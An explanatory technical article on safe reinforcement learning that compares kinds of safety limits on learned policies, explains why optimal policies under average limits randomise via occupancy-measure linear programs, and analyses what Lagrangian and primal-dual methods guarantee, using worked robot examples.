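# Safety limits on learned policies under hidden information and randomised play

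## What does it mean for a policy to keep within a safety limit?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A complete sequence of states and actions is called a run. The agent aims to maximise its expected total reward per run, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

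The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can distinguish. A policy is randomised if it gives more than one action positive probability in some situation, and deterministic otherwise. If the agent can see the state and has no safety limit, there is always an optimal deterministic policy. Under a safety limit that applies on average, there may not be one, because choosing randomly between a rewarding action and a safe one can use exactly the risk that the limit allows.

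For example, a robot can take a fast route, which earns a reward of 10, or a slow one, which earns 4 and carries no risk. The road is icy with probability 0.2. The fast route causes a collision with probability 0.1 on ice and is harmless on a dry road, so its overall risk is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The robot's owner accepts a risk of at most 0.01. If the robot can see the ice, its policy can treat icy and dry days differently; otherwise, it must take the fast route with the same probability every day.

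In the second case the state is hidden, and all the agent ever receives is an observation $o$, such as a sensor reading, with a probability $Z(o \mid s',a)$ that depends on the new state and the last action. The agent's history $h_t$ is everything it has done and observed before step $t$. From the history it can compute a belief, the probability of each state given that history, and Bayes' rule carries the belief forward one step:

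$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; Z(o_t \mid s',a_t)\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s).$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, and the factor $Z$ reweights each state by how well it fits the reading. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that starts with a belief of 0.5 that a tunnel has rocks and has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. One reading of "rocky" raises that belief to 0.8. A robot with no ice sensor keeps its starting belief of 0.2.

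### Why the limit stands apart from the reward

The designer assigns a cost $c(s,a)$ to unsafe behaviour and keeps it separate from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of maximising reward while keeping the expected cost, averaged over all runs from the start, below a limit. The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which deals with a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and optimises one of them subject to inequalities on the others. Work on safe learning adopted this format, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses it, with the reward measuring task performance and the cost measuring safety. When the state is hidden, the problem becomes a constrained partially observable Markov decision process (constrained POMDP). The policy may then use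 the whole history, and *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that the best policy may need all of it, however long it grows.

One alternative to a safety limit is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, considered this for a chemical plant that might explode, where the reward is the plant's yield. They thought it inappropriate to include the harm of an explosion in that reward, particularly where lives are at stake. Their more practical objection was that a penalty leaves the actual risk unknown. In the robot example, a penalty of 100 per collision lowers the expected worth of the fast route from 10 to 8, so the robot still takes it every day and collides on 2% of runs. A penalty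 of 1,000 lowers it to −10, and the robot never takes the fast route. Neither penalty has any visible connection with the 0.01 that the owner asked for.

The connection is even harder to find in larger problems. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) note that no simple relation links safety weights to violation probabilities, and that too large a weight can produce a policy that is safe because it never completes the task. However, they prove that weights and limits give the same set of best trade-offs for a relaxed version of the problem and a rich enough class of policies. So a separate limit is useful mostly because people can usually say what risk they will accept, but rarely which weight would produce it.

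Recent robot experiments support this. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to squat without letting its body drop below 0.4 metres. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, did about as well as their constrained method when its safety penalty had the right weight. But the right weight varied a great deal from task to task, and they saw no way to choose it beforehand. When a drone had to avoid obstacles, raising the penalties made PPO's training unstable.

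### Four kinds of limit

"Keep it safe" can mean several different inequalities. The most common one in reinforcement learning limits the expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over all the runs that policy $\pi$ can produce, $T$ is the last step and $d$ is the limit. Many versions also discount the costs. The constraint guarantees little about any one run. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) observe in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a policy may violate safety on every run and still satisfy the constraint, as long as the violations are small enough.

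A second inequality limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during a run. With $U$ for the set of unsafe states,

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t\in U \text{ for some } t\le T\big)\le \delta .$$

Control theorists call this a joint chance constraint, to distinguish it from a limit on the probability of an unsafe state at each step separately. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) uses the stepwise form to limit the probability that search-and-rescue vehicles are in certain regions at any given moment. For accidents, the stepwise form is much looser than it looks, because a risk of 0.01 at each of 100 independent steps gives a 63% chance of at least one accident. Limits on expected cost and on the probability of an event in a run are both average limits, because they average over all runs from the start.

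A hard limit must hold on every run that has positive probability:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k} c(s_t,a_t)\le B \text{ for every } k\le T\Big)=1 .$$

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) uses fuel to motivate a hard limit, since a car can run out of petrol even if its expected use is within the limit. Refuelling is a negative cost in the paper's model, so the inequality has to hold at every step $k$ and not just at the end. A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how far a hard limit and an average limit can differ. One action brings a unit of reward and a unit of damage, and the other stops both. Under a hard limit of 5, the best policy takes the damaging action exactly five times on every run. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, an optimal policy without memory repeats the damaging action with probability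 5/6 at each step. Mean damage is still 5, but a sixth of the runs have none and about 13% have more than ten units.

The last kind of limit follows the agent through the run. A per-history limit holds the expected future cost down after every history $h_t$ that the policy can reach:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T} c(s_k,a_k)\,\Big|\,h_t\Big]\le d .$$

Ho and colleagues proposed a similar limit for hidden states that also counts the cost already incurred, as the agent estimated it at the time. They present it as a compromise between limits on the average, which let low-cost histories offset high-cost ones, and worst-case limits, which can be too strict for an agent that never knows its state for certain.

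Suppose the cost is never negative and these limits all use the same bound $B$. A hard limit then implies the per-history limit, because if no run costs more than $B$, the expected remaining cost cannot exceed $B$ after any history. The per-history limit implies the average limit, because the start of the run is itself a history.

A policy can keep within the average limit but break the per-history limit, or keep within the per-history limit but break the hard limit. Suppose the robot sees the ice, takes the fast route on three icy days in ten, and otherwise takes the slow route. Its overall risk is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, which is within the average limit. But once it has seen ice, its risk is 0.03, three times what a per-history limit of 0.01 allows. Suppose instead that it cannot see the ice and takes the fast route one day in four. Its risk at the moment of choice is 0.005, which is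 within the per-history limit, but one run in 200 still ends in a collision. The policy therefore breaks a hard limit of 0.01, because each of those runs has a collision cost of 1.

Stricter limits usually reduce the reward a policy can achieve. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts seven common formulations and treats this as the main trade-off between limits that apply on average and limits that must hold with certainty. The differences can matter less for computation. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) treats expected-cost, probability and almost-sure limits as one family and gives a single approximation algorithm for all of them.

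### From a probability to an expected cost

Most CMDP methods need a cost that adds up step by step. Whether anything unsafe happened in a run doesn't add up this way, because one skid and fifty skids both make the run unsafe. Geibel and Wysotzki solved this problem for accidents that end the run. They assign a cost of 1 when the run ends in an error state and 0 at all other times, without discounting. The total cost is then 1 if the run has an accident and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the probability of an accident. The robot's collision is an accident of this kind, so the expected cost of always taking the fast route is the probability of a collision, 0.02.

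If the run continues after the unsafe event, the state has to record that the event has happened. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) adds a binary variable that starts at 1 and drops to 0 for good once the run leaves the safe set, so that its expected final value is the probability of a safe run. An endless run has no final value. For that case Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, keep the binary variable, $\xi_t$, and add a second one that marks the moment of the drop:

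$$\xi_{t+1}=\xi_t\cdot\mathbf 1[s_{t+1}\notin U],\qquad \psi_{t+1}=\xi_t-\xi_{t+1}.$$

From a safe start, with $\xi_0=1$ and $\psi_0=0$, the variable $\psi_t$ equals 1 at the first unsafe step and 0 at every other step. Its expectation is the probability that the first violation falls at step $t$. A run can have only one first violation, so these probabilities simply add:

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\psi_t]=\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t\in U\text{ for some }t\big).$$

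This is an exact equality, so a limit on the probability of an unsafe event is an ordinary CMDP limit over a slightly larger state. That larger state lets the policy act differently before and after the first violation.

Once a run has violated the limit, further violations in that run are not counted, and a failed run may even take little effort. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 and otherwise save effort. The standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy, and otherwise took a long, safe route. When Schmid and colleagues optimised the effort of successful runs only, the average effort of those runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7. Both policies were built to the same safety limit, so the limit alone does not determine how a policy uses the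 failures it is allowed.

Many designers skip the extra variables and charge 1 for every unsafe step. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in a run. Since $N$ is at least 1 on every unsafe run,

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(N\ge 1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[N]\;=\;\mathbb{P}_\pi(N\ge1)\cdot\mathbb{E}_\pi[N\mid N\ge1].$$

Keeping the expected count below $\delta$ thus keeps the probability below $\delta$. Wachi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both rely on this union bound. The converse fails because, as the right-hand side shows, the expected count exceeds the probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in an unsafe run. If a vehicle slides into a ditch on 1% of runs and sits there for fifty steps, the probability is 0.01 and the expected count is 0.5. To bring the count down to 0.01, it would have to cut the probability to 0.0002. The two limits always coincide only when $\delta=0$.

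Chen and colleagues bound the reward lost by using the stricter limit. If the policy class can represent every policy, the loss is at most $\lambda\,\delta\,T/(T+1)$, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that measures how quickly reward falls as the limit on the average share of safe steps tightens. The loss is small when safety is easy to achieve, but can be large otherwise.

Discounting the cost weakens the implication, because late accidents count for less. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for how much. For 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and a target risk of 0.01, it guarantees only that the risk is at most about 0.017. They still trained on a discounted running cost, because a plain yes-or-no cost for the whole run tended to stall learning.

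A safety guarantee can cover only the final policy from training, or every policy the agent uses while it learns. For the second kind, Mestres and colleagues prove a high-probability bound on how far each policy exceeds the limit. A guarantee can also cover each individual run, which requires a hard limit.

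## Why do the best policies under an average limit randomise?

The robot that cannot see the ice is the simplest case. The start is the only situation it can distinguish, and the ice matters only through the fast route's overall risk of 0.02, so the problem is a fully visible CMDP with one state. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, then

$$\text{expected reward}=10p+4(1-p)=4+6p,\qquad \text{risk}=0.02\,p .$$

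Of the two deterministic policies, "always fast" breaks the limit of 0.01 and "always slow" earns only 4. With $p=1/2$ the robot earns 7 at a risk of exactly 0.01. No policy within the limit earns more, because the limit requires $p\le 1/2$ and the reward rises with $p$.

Longer problems are harder to solve this way. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe show that the probability of reaching a state late in a run depends on a product of the action probabilities at all earlier steps. This makes the expected cost a non-convex function of the policy, so a direct search over policies can stop at a local optimum. The standard solution is to change the variables.

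### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The new variables count visits. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ gives, for each pair of a state and an action, the expected number of times that the agent takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted:

$$x_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

The expected discounted reward is then $\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and the expected discounted cost is $\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Both are linear in $x_\pi$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward and cost, whatever $r$ and $c$ are.

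An arbitrary table of non-negative numbers need not be the occupancy measure of any policy, because the visits have to balance. Every visit to a state is either the start of a run or an arrival from the step before. With $\mu(s)$ for the probability that a run starts in $s$, the whole problem becomes

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x\ge 0}\quad &\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\sum_{a}x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s',\\ &\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d .\end{aligned}$$

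This is a linear program: it maximises a linear function under linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves it. The policy comes from dividing the visits to each action by all the visits to the state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')} .$$

In a state that is never visited, the policy can choose any action. For the robot, the two variables are the probabilities of the two routes. The balance equation makes them add up to 1, the limit is $0.02\,x(\text{start},\text{fast})\le 0.01$, and the solution gives each route a probability of one half.

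The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof that this division recovers the right policy. Once the action probabilities are fixed, the balance equations have only one solution for the visits, because the discount factor is below 1. The table $x$ solves them, so it is the occupancy measure of the policy computed from it. The argument also covers policies that use the agent's whole history. The occupancy measure of such a policy satisfies the same equations, and dividing that measure in the same way gives a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same expected reward and cost. So when the state is visible, memory cannot improve the best result under an average limit.

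Other time horizons need small changes. For runs with a fixed number of steps, *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) counts visits separately at each step, and the resulting policy may depend on the step as well as the state. The balance equations, written out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), then set the visits to a state at one step equal to the arrivals from the step before. For endless runs with limits on long-run averages, $x(s,a)$ is the fraction of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses the same construction for continuous states, with integrals in place of sums.

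### Why the optimum can lie between deterministic policies

The tables that satisfy the balance equations form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that usually has many dimensions. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) states that the polytope's corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner, so an agent without a limit never needs to randomise.

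A limit on expected cost cuts off the part of the polytope where the cost is too high. If that part contained all the best corners, the new optimum lies on the cut. The cut has corners where it crosses an edge between two old corners, and a point inside an edge is a weighted average of two deterministic policies. The robot's polytope is a line segment from "always slow" to "always fast", and the limit of 0.01 cuts it in the middle. With a limit of 0.02, the cut would pass exactly through the corner "always fast", and the robot would not need to randomise.

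The amount of reward gained by randomising depends on the problem. The blog post gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. A run that starts on the right earns a reward of 1 and a safety score of 1. In the left state the agent can stay, for a reward and score of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a score of −1. The average safety score must not fall below 0. If 51% of runs start on the left, the only deterministic policy within the limit is to stay in the left state every time, which earns 0.49 on average. A randomised policy can move right on about 96% of the left starts and earn 0.98. The best possible average without any limit is 1, so randomising recovers nearly all the reward that the deterministic policy loses.

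If 80% of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right from there only a quarter of the time. The best choice in the left state depends on how often runs start on the right, because safe starts there leave room under the average limit for risky moves from the left. Without a limit, one policy is best from every starting point. The usual method for such problems, backward induction, works from the last step to the first and picks the best action in each state separately. It fails under the limit because, as El Chamie and Açıkmeşe explain, constraints tie together the choices in different states.

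### How much randomisation is needed?

The best policies need very little randomisation. Suppose there are $m$ limits and the solver returns a corner of the cut polytope. The corner is fixed by one balance equation for each state that the policy visits, plus at most one equation for each limit, and it has at most as many positive entries as there are equations. Every visited state needs at least one positive entry, since the agent has to do something there. At most $m$ positive entries remain, so the policy randomises in at most $m$ states.

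Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved a bound for discounted problems with a countably infinite number of states: if some policy meets the $m$ limits, then some optimal policy uses at most $m$ more actions than a deterministic one would. Altman also covers the number of randomisations under discounted costs. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the same bound for long-run averages if every deterministic policy ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting (the "unichain" condition). The bound does not depend on the number of states, so a delivery robot with a million states and three limits needs to randomise in at most three of them.

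The result can also be stated in terms of mixture policies, which draw one deterministic policy at the start and follow it to the end. With $m$ limits, a mixture of $m+1$ deterministic policies is enough. Denardo and colleagues add that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. Under a single limit, the mixture therefore needs at most two policies, which differ in only one state. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this bound for long-run averages by counting only the limits that the optimal policy reaches.

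For problems in which every run eventually ends, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) prove in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* that a mixture of $d+1$ deterministic policies can exactly match any policy's expected totals on $d$ criteria, not just an optimal policy's. The result requires a condition that rules out policies that put off the end indefinitely. The $d$ criteria include the reward as well as the costs, so matching an arbitrary policy can take one more component than reaching the optimum, which always lies on the boundary of what is attainable.

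### One coin at the start, or one at each step

The robot makes a single choice per run, so it makes no difference when it tosses the coin. Suppose instead that a run consists of ten trips, each with a fresh chance of ice, that the robot keeps going after a collision, and that the owner allows 0.1 expected collisions per run. The robot can toss a fair coin once and take the same route ten times, or toss it again before every trip. Both policies visit each route equally often on each trip, so the linear program cannot tell them apart. Over individual runs they behave differently:

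| | One coin at the start | A coin before each trip |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 70 | 70 |
| Expected number of collisions | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward from a single run | 40 or 100 | 58 to 82 in 89% of runs |
| Probability of at least one collision | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Probability of two or more collisions | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A single coin flip puts all the risk in half of the runs. Compared with ten flips, slightly fewer runs have a collision, but twice as many have more than one, and once the coin comes up "fast", the expected number of collisions in that run is twice the limit. An owner who fears any collision should prefer the single flip, and one who could tolerate a first collision but not a second should prefer ten. A limit on the probability of at least one collision needs a larger state, and with that state the two policies have different occupancy measures, so the linear program does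 distinguish them.

Both methods use a fair coin in the ten-trip example, but their probabilities generally differ because an action can affect how often the agent comes back to the same choice. Denardo and colleagues show how to convert a randomised choice in one state into a draw at the start. Their conversion divides the probability of each action by the number of discounted visits the state would receive if the agent always chose that action there, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

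Suppose a robot at a junction can either wait, and face the same choice at the next step, or go, which ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, always waiting gives the junction 10 discounted visits and always going gives it 1. If the robot instead flips a fair coin at each step, dividing each action's probability by the corresponding number of visits gives weights of 0.5/10 for waiting and 0.5/1 for going. Scaled to sum to 1, these weights give the matching draw at the start, which picks "always wait" with probability 1/11 and "always go" with probability 10/11.

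The two versions have the same expected reward and cost but produce different runs. Under the single draw, one run in eleven never leaves the junction. When the robot flips a coin at each step, it always leaves eventually. In some of these runs it waits twice and then goes, which no mixture of the two deterministic policies can produce.

Feinberg and Shwartz found a compromise between the two. A policy that randomises by state may have to do so again each time it returns to that state, possibly forever. They prove that some optimal policy also exists that randomises only before a fixed step and is deterministic from then on, and that its randomisation adds at most $m$ extra actions over the whole period.

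### What the linear program guarantees

When the state is visible and the model is known, the solution meets the limit exactly, and no policy of any kind within the limit earns more. If no policy can meet the limit, the solver proves it. The computation takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions, but a state with fifty yes-or-no components has about $10^{15}$ possible values.

The reward and the costs must also share a discount factor. The blog post cites a 2000 result by Feinberg that when there are many limits, each with its own discount factor, even deciding whether any policy satisfies them all is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Long-run averages also need extra conditions. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* finds that without the unichain condition or a similar one, the optimal policy may have to randomise and change over time.

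The most demanding assumption is that the model is correct. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states that the linear program yields an optimal policy when the transition probabilities are known. An error in these probabilities leads directly to excess risk, because the optimal policy normally uses the whole allowance. If the road is icy on 30% of days instead of 20%, the robot's fair coin gives a risk of 0.015, which is 50% more than the owner accepted. To stay within the limit when the road is icy on up to 30% of days, the owner must lower the probability of the fast route to 1/3, which reduces the expected reward from 7 to 6.

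The starting distribution $\mu$ is also part of the model. In the two-state example, a policy computed for 51% left starts breaks the limit if 80% of starts are actually left. Long-run averages can avoid this problem. In the sensor paper, every state can be reached from every other, and the constrained optimum does not depend on where the system starts.

Even with a perfect model, the guarantee covers only the average over runs.

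### Objections to deploying a randomised policy

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random or runs out of fuel. He argues that deterministic policies are predictable, easy to implement and better for coordinating several agents. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, also say that random actions are often prohibitive in safety-critical work.

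The two faults in McMahan's car have different causes. It runs out of fuel because the limit holds only on average, and a deterministic policy under the same limit could run out too. It changes lanes at random because its policy randomises, but drawing one fixed policy at the start of the journey and following it throughout would prevent the erratic switching. Anyone who knew which policy was drawn could predict what the car would do in each situation. The bound on randomisations also helps, because under one limit the two candidate policies differ in a single state, and an inspector can examine that one choice.

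Giving up randomisation altogether lowers the robot's reward from 7 to 4, and finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard in general. There are several ways to keep some of the benefit without randomising. For a single limit on a long-run average, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that a "round-robin" policy, which switches between actions on a fixed schedule, is also optimal. The robot would take the fast route every other day. Its risk would average 0.01 over time, but it would be 0.02 on every fast day, and anyone could predict which days those are. An owner of a thousand robots could get the same average on a single day by assigning half of them to each route.

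In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the agent learns with a randomised policy, and the designer switches the randomness off before deployment. The robot would then have to accept either a reward of 4 or a risk of 0.02, so the method only suits problems where some deterministic policy does nearly as well as the best randomised one.

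Rozada and colleagues identify a large class of such problems. If the state is continuous, and no single exact state has positive probability at the start or after any transition, then deterministic policies can achieve every combination of expected reward and cost that randomised ones can. They consider the assumption mild, since physical systems usually have continuous noise. A policy can use this noise in place of a coin toss. For example, a robot with a very precise thermometer could take the fast route whenever the seventh decimal of the reading is even. This rule is deterministic but has the same average risk as tossing a coin.

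The thermometer rule does little to answer the blog post's objections, which concern accountability, reproducibility and explanation. If a website chooses what each customer sees by rolling a die, people will ask who is responsible for the result and why it came out as it did. According to the post, carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers can make the decisions reproducible, but the other two problems remain unsolved. An investigator can use a recorded seed or temperature to reconstruct why the robot took the fast route on the day of a collision. The owner would still have to justify a rule that exposed people to the risk on that day but not on another, when the robot had the same information about the road on both days.

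## What does the Lagrangian method guarantee, and for which policy?

Many learning agents have no model of the world and face far too many states to list, so they cannot use the linear program. The Lagrangian method avoids both problems by penalising the agent for each unit of cost. With the penalty fixed, the agent faces an ordinary problem without a limit, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can handle. The designer then has to find the right penalty and a policy to go with it.

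### From a limit to a price

Write $R(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy and $C(\pi)$ for its expected cost. For a price $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so maximising $L$ over policies means solving a Markov decision process with reward $r-\lambda c$ and no limit. The maximum of $L$ for each $\lambda$ is the dual function, $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$.

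Let $P^*$ be the highest reward that any policy can earn within the limit. A policy within the limit has $C(\pi)\le d$, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore at least $P^*$, whatever the price. The dual problem is to find the price that gives the lowest of these upper bounds:

$$D^*=\min_{\lambda\ge 0} D(\lambda).$$

This problem has one variable per limit, regardless of the number of states. It is also convex, because $D$ is a maximum of linear functions of $\lambda$, so a downhill search cannot stop at a local minimum that is not global.

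For the robot without an ice sensor, which takes the fast route with probability $p$,

$$L(p,\lambda)=4+6p-\lambda(0.02p-0.01)=4+0.01\lambda+(6-0.02\lambda)\,p .$$

When the penalty $\lambda$ per collision is below 300, the coefficient of $p$ is positive and the best reply is always the fast route. Above 300, the best reply is always the slow route. At exactly 300, the extra reward of 6 divided by the extra risk of 0.02, every mix of the two is equally good. The dual function falls as $10-0.01\lambda$ up to $\lambda=300$ and then rises as $4+0.01\lambda$. Its minimum is 7, the robot's average reward when it chooses the route by tossing a fair coin.

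### Why the two values agree

The difference $D^*-P^*$ is the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that it is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. This result is not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a positive gap.

The proof relies on the best reward being a concave function of the limit. If two policies are the best for two different limits, the average of their occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, so some policy has the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. That policy meets the average of the two limits, so the best reward there is at least the average of the two best rewards. Strong duality (the absence of a gap) follows from this concavity, and the optimal Lagrange multiplier is the slope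 of the function at the chosen limit. For the robot, the best reward is $4+300d$ for a limit $d$ up to 0.02 and 10 for any higher limit, so the multiplier at 0.01 is 300.

The averaging step works only with randomised policies. If the robot could use only deterministic ones, the best reward would stay at 4 until the limit reached 0.02 and then jump to 10. The dual function would not change, because one of the two deterministic policies maximises the Lagrangian at every multiplier. The dual value would therefore still be 7, while the best permitted reward would be 4, leaving a gap of 3.

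In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the linear program already implies a zero gap, even without a strictly safe policy. Slater's condition still matters there because it puts a ceiling on the price. Suppose that a policy $\bar\pi$ stays below the limit by $\xi=d-C(\bar\pi)$. At the right price $\lambda^*$ its Lagrangian cannot exceed $D^*=P^*$, so

$$R(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\xi\le P^*,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \lambda^*\le\frac{P^*-R(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

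"Always slow" earns 4 and leaves a slack of 0.01, so the ceiling on the robot's Lagrange multiplier is (7 − 4)/0.01 = 300. If the owner accepted no risk, no policy would be strictly safe, and every multiplier from 300 upwards would be correct. Many algorithms use the ceiling to keep the multiplier in a bounded range, and their error bounds get worse as the slack shrinks.

Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within a total error of $\epsilon$ in each state. Solving the dual problem over networks then gives a value $D^*_\theta$ with

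$$P^*\;\ge\; D^*_\theta\;\ge\; P^*-\big(B_0+\|\lambda_\epsilon\|_1 B\big)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the costs of a single step, and $\|\lambda_\epsilon\|_1$ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for slightly tighter limits. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the action probabilities becomes 0.1 before it is multiplied by the term in brackets. The loss is therefore small only if the network is accurate and the sum of the multipliers is moderate.

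Paternain and colleagues add that many networks used in practice do not meet the assumption, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A network that outputs a single bell curve cannot pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right without also sometimes steering into it.

### The loop that finds the price

Starting from some price $\lambda_1$, often zero, the algorithm repeats three steps:

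1. Improve the policy for the reward $r-\lambda_k c$.
2. Estimate the expected cost $C(\pi_k)$ of the new policy.
3. Set $\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(C(\pi_k)-d)\}$.

The Lagrange multiplier rises if the cost is over the limit and falls if it is under, at a rate set by the step size $\eta$. In every round, dual descent finds the best policy for the current multiplier. Primal-dual methods make only one or a few improvements to the policy before they update the multiplier, so each round takes much less computation.

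Suppose the robot uses dual descent with a step size of 8,000. Each round on the fast route exceeds the limit by 0.01 and raises the Lagrange multiplier by 80, and each round on the slow route lowers it by 80. The multiplier goes 0, 80, 160, 240, 320, then alternates between 240 and 320, while the policy alternates between "always fast" and "always slow". With a step size of 800, the multiplier ends up alternating between 296 and 304, much closer to 300, but the policy still alternates between the same two routes.

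The average over rounds does converge. The third step never sets the price below $\lambda_k+\eta(C(\pi_k)-d)$, and adding this up over $K$ rounds gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(C(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{K+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta K}.$$

As long as the Lagrange multiplier stays bounded, the average excess over the risk limit shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of rounds. In 100 rounds with a step size of 8,000, the robot takes the fast route 52 times and the slow route 48 times, for an average risk of 0.0104. After 1,000 rounds, the average risk is 0.01004.

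Paternain and colleagues bound the number of multiplier updates that dual descent needs, provided that the learning algorithm in the first step always comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for the current multiplier. Their bound concerns the dual value $D(\lambda_K)$, which can be close to $P^*$ while the policy is far from optimal. When the multiplier is 304, the robot's dual value is 7.04, but the policy that attains it always takes the slow route and earns 4. When it is 296, the dual value is again 7.04, and the policy has twice the permitted risk.

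In their test, an agent on a grid had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and had to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with probability 0.99. The duality gap nearly vanished when they solved the first step exactly, and shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step per round. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases. When they forced the policy to treat large blocks of the grid as one state, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent learned no successful policy.

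### Why the right price does not give the right policy

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighting of the rewards leads to the optimal policy. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and at a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. Choosing between its two options by tossing a fair coin at every step is optimal, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

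The Lagrangian method replaces the two requirements with weights. The agent earns 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ at the first site and $\lambda_2$ at the second. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy goes to that site and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal, including one that stays at the first site for ever. These weights are the correct multipliers and the duality gap is zero, but they give no basis for choosing one policy over another.

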